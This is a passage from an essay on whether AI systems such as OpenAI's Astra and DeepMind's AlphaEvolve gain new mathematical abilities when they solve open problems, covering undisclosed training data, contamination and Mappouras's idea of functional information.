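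Undisclosed training data are a bigger obstacle. No complete proof of problem 548 was public, but nobody outside OpenAI can search Astra's training data to see how close the nearest partial proof came. If the data included most of the steps, Astra contributed less than it seems.

A system can also produce a new result without gaining a new ability. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, using three different arguments, so it probably had the ability before the first attempt. Like the chat systems that drew clocks, it retained nothing between attempts, so the successes added no ability in Mappouras's sense. Astra gained the ability earlier, during training. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved none of the 68 conjectures under the same conditions, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two models.

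AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during a search either. The search adds the new method to a collection of programs, so AlphaEvolve has kept a new ability if we count that collection as part of the system. Otherwise, the language model has just produced some useful text.

A result can become a lasting ability of later models if they train on it. Adamczewski and Bloom treat this as contamination and suggest excluding any problem whose solution was public before a model's training ended. That exclusion is sensible for a test, but students also learn theorems that someone else proved. Mappouras would count learning from the result as training, with the earlier system as the teacher.

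That is awkward for his argument that the world's total functional information grows only through a system in the generating state. Before AlphaEvolve's search, no person or machine could multiply 4×4 complex matrices using a 48-multiplication method that extends to larger matrices, and now any computer can. Either the total grew while a program was searching, or the method was only a combination and the total didn't grow. In the second case, it didn't grow in 1969 either.
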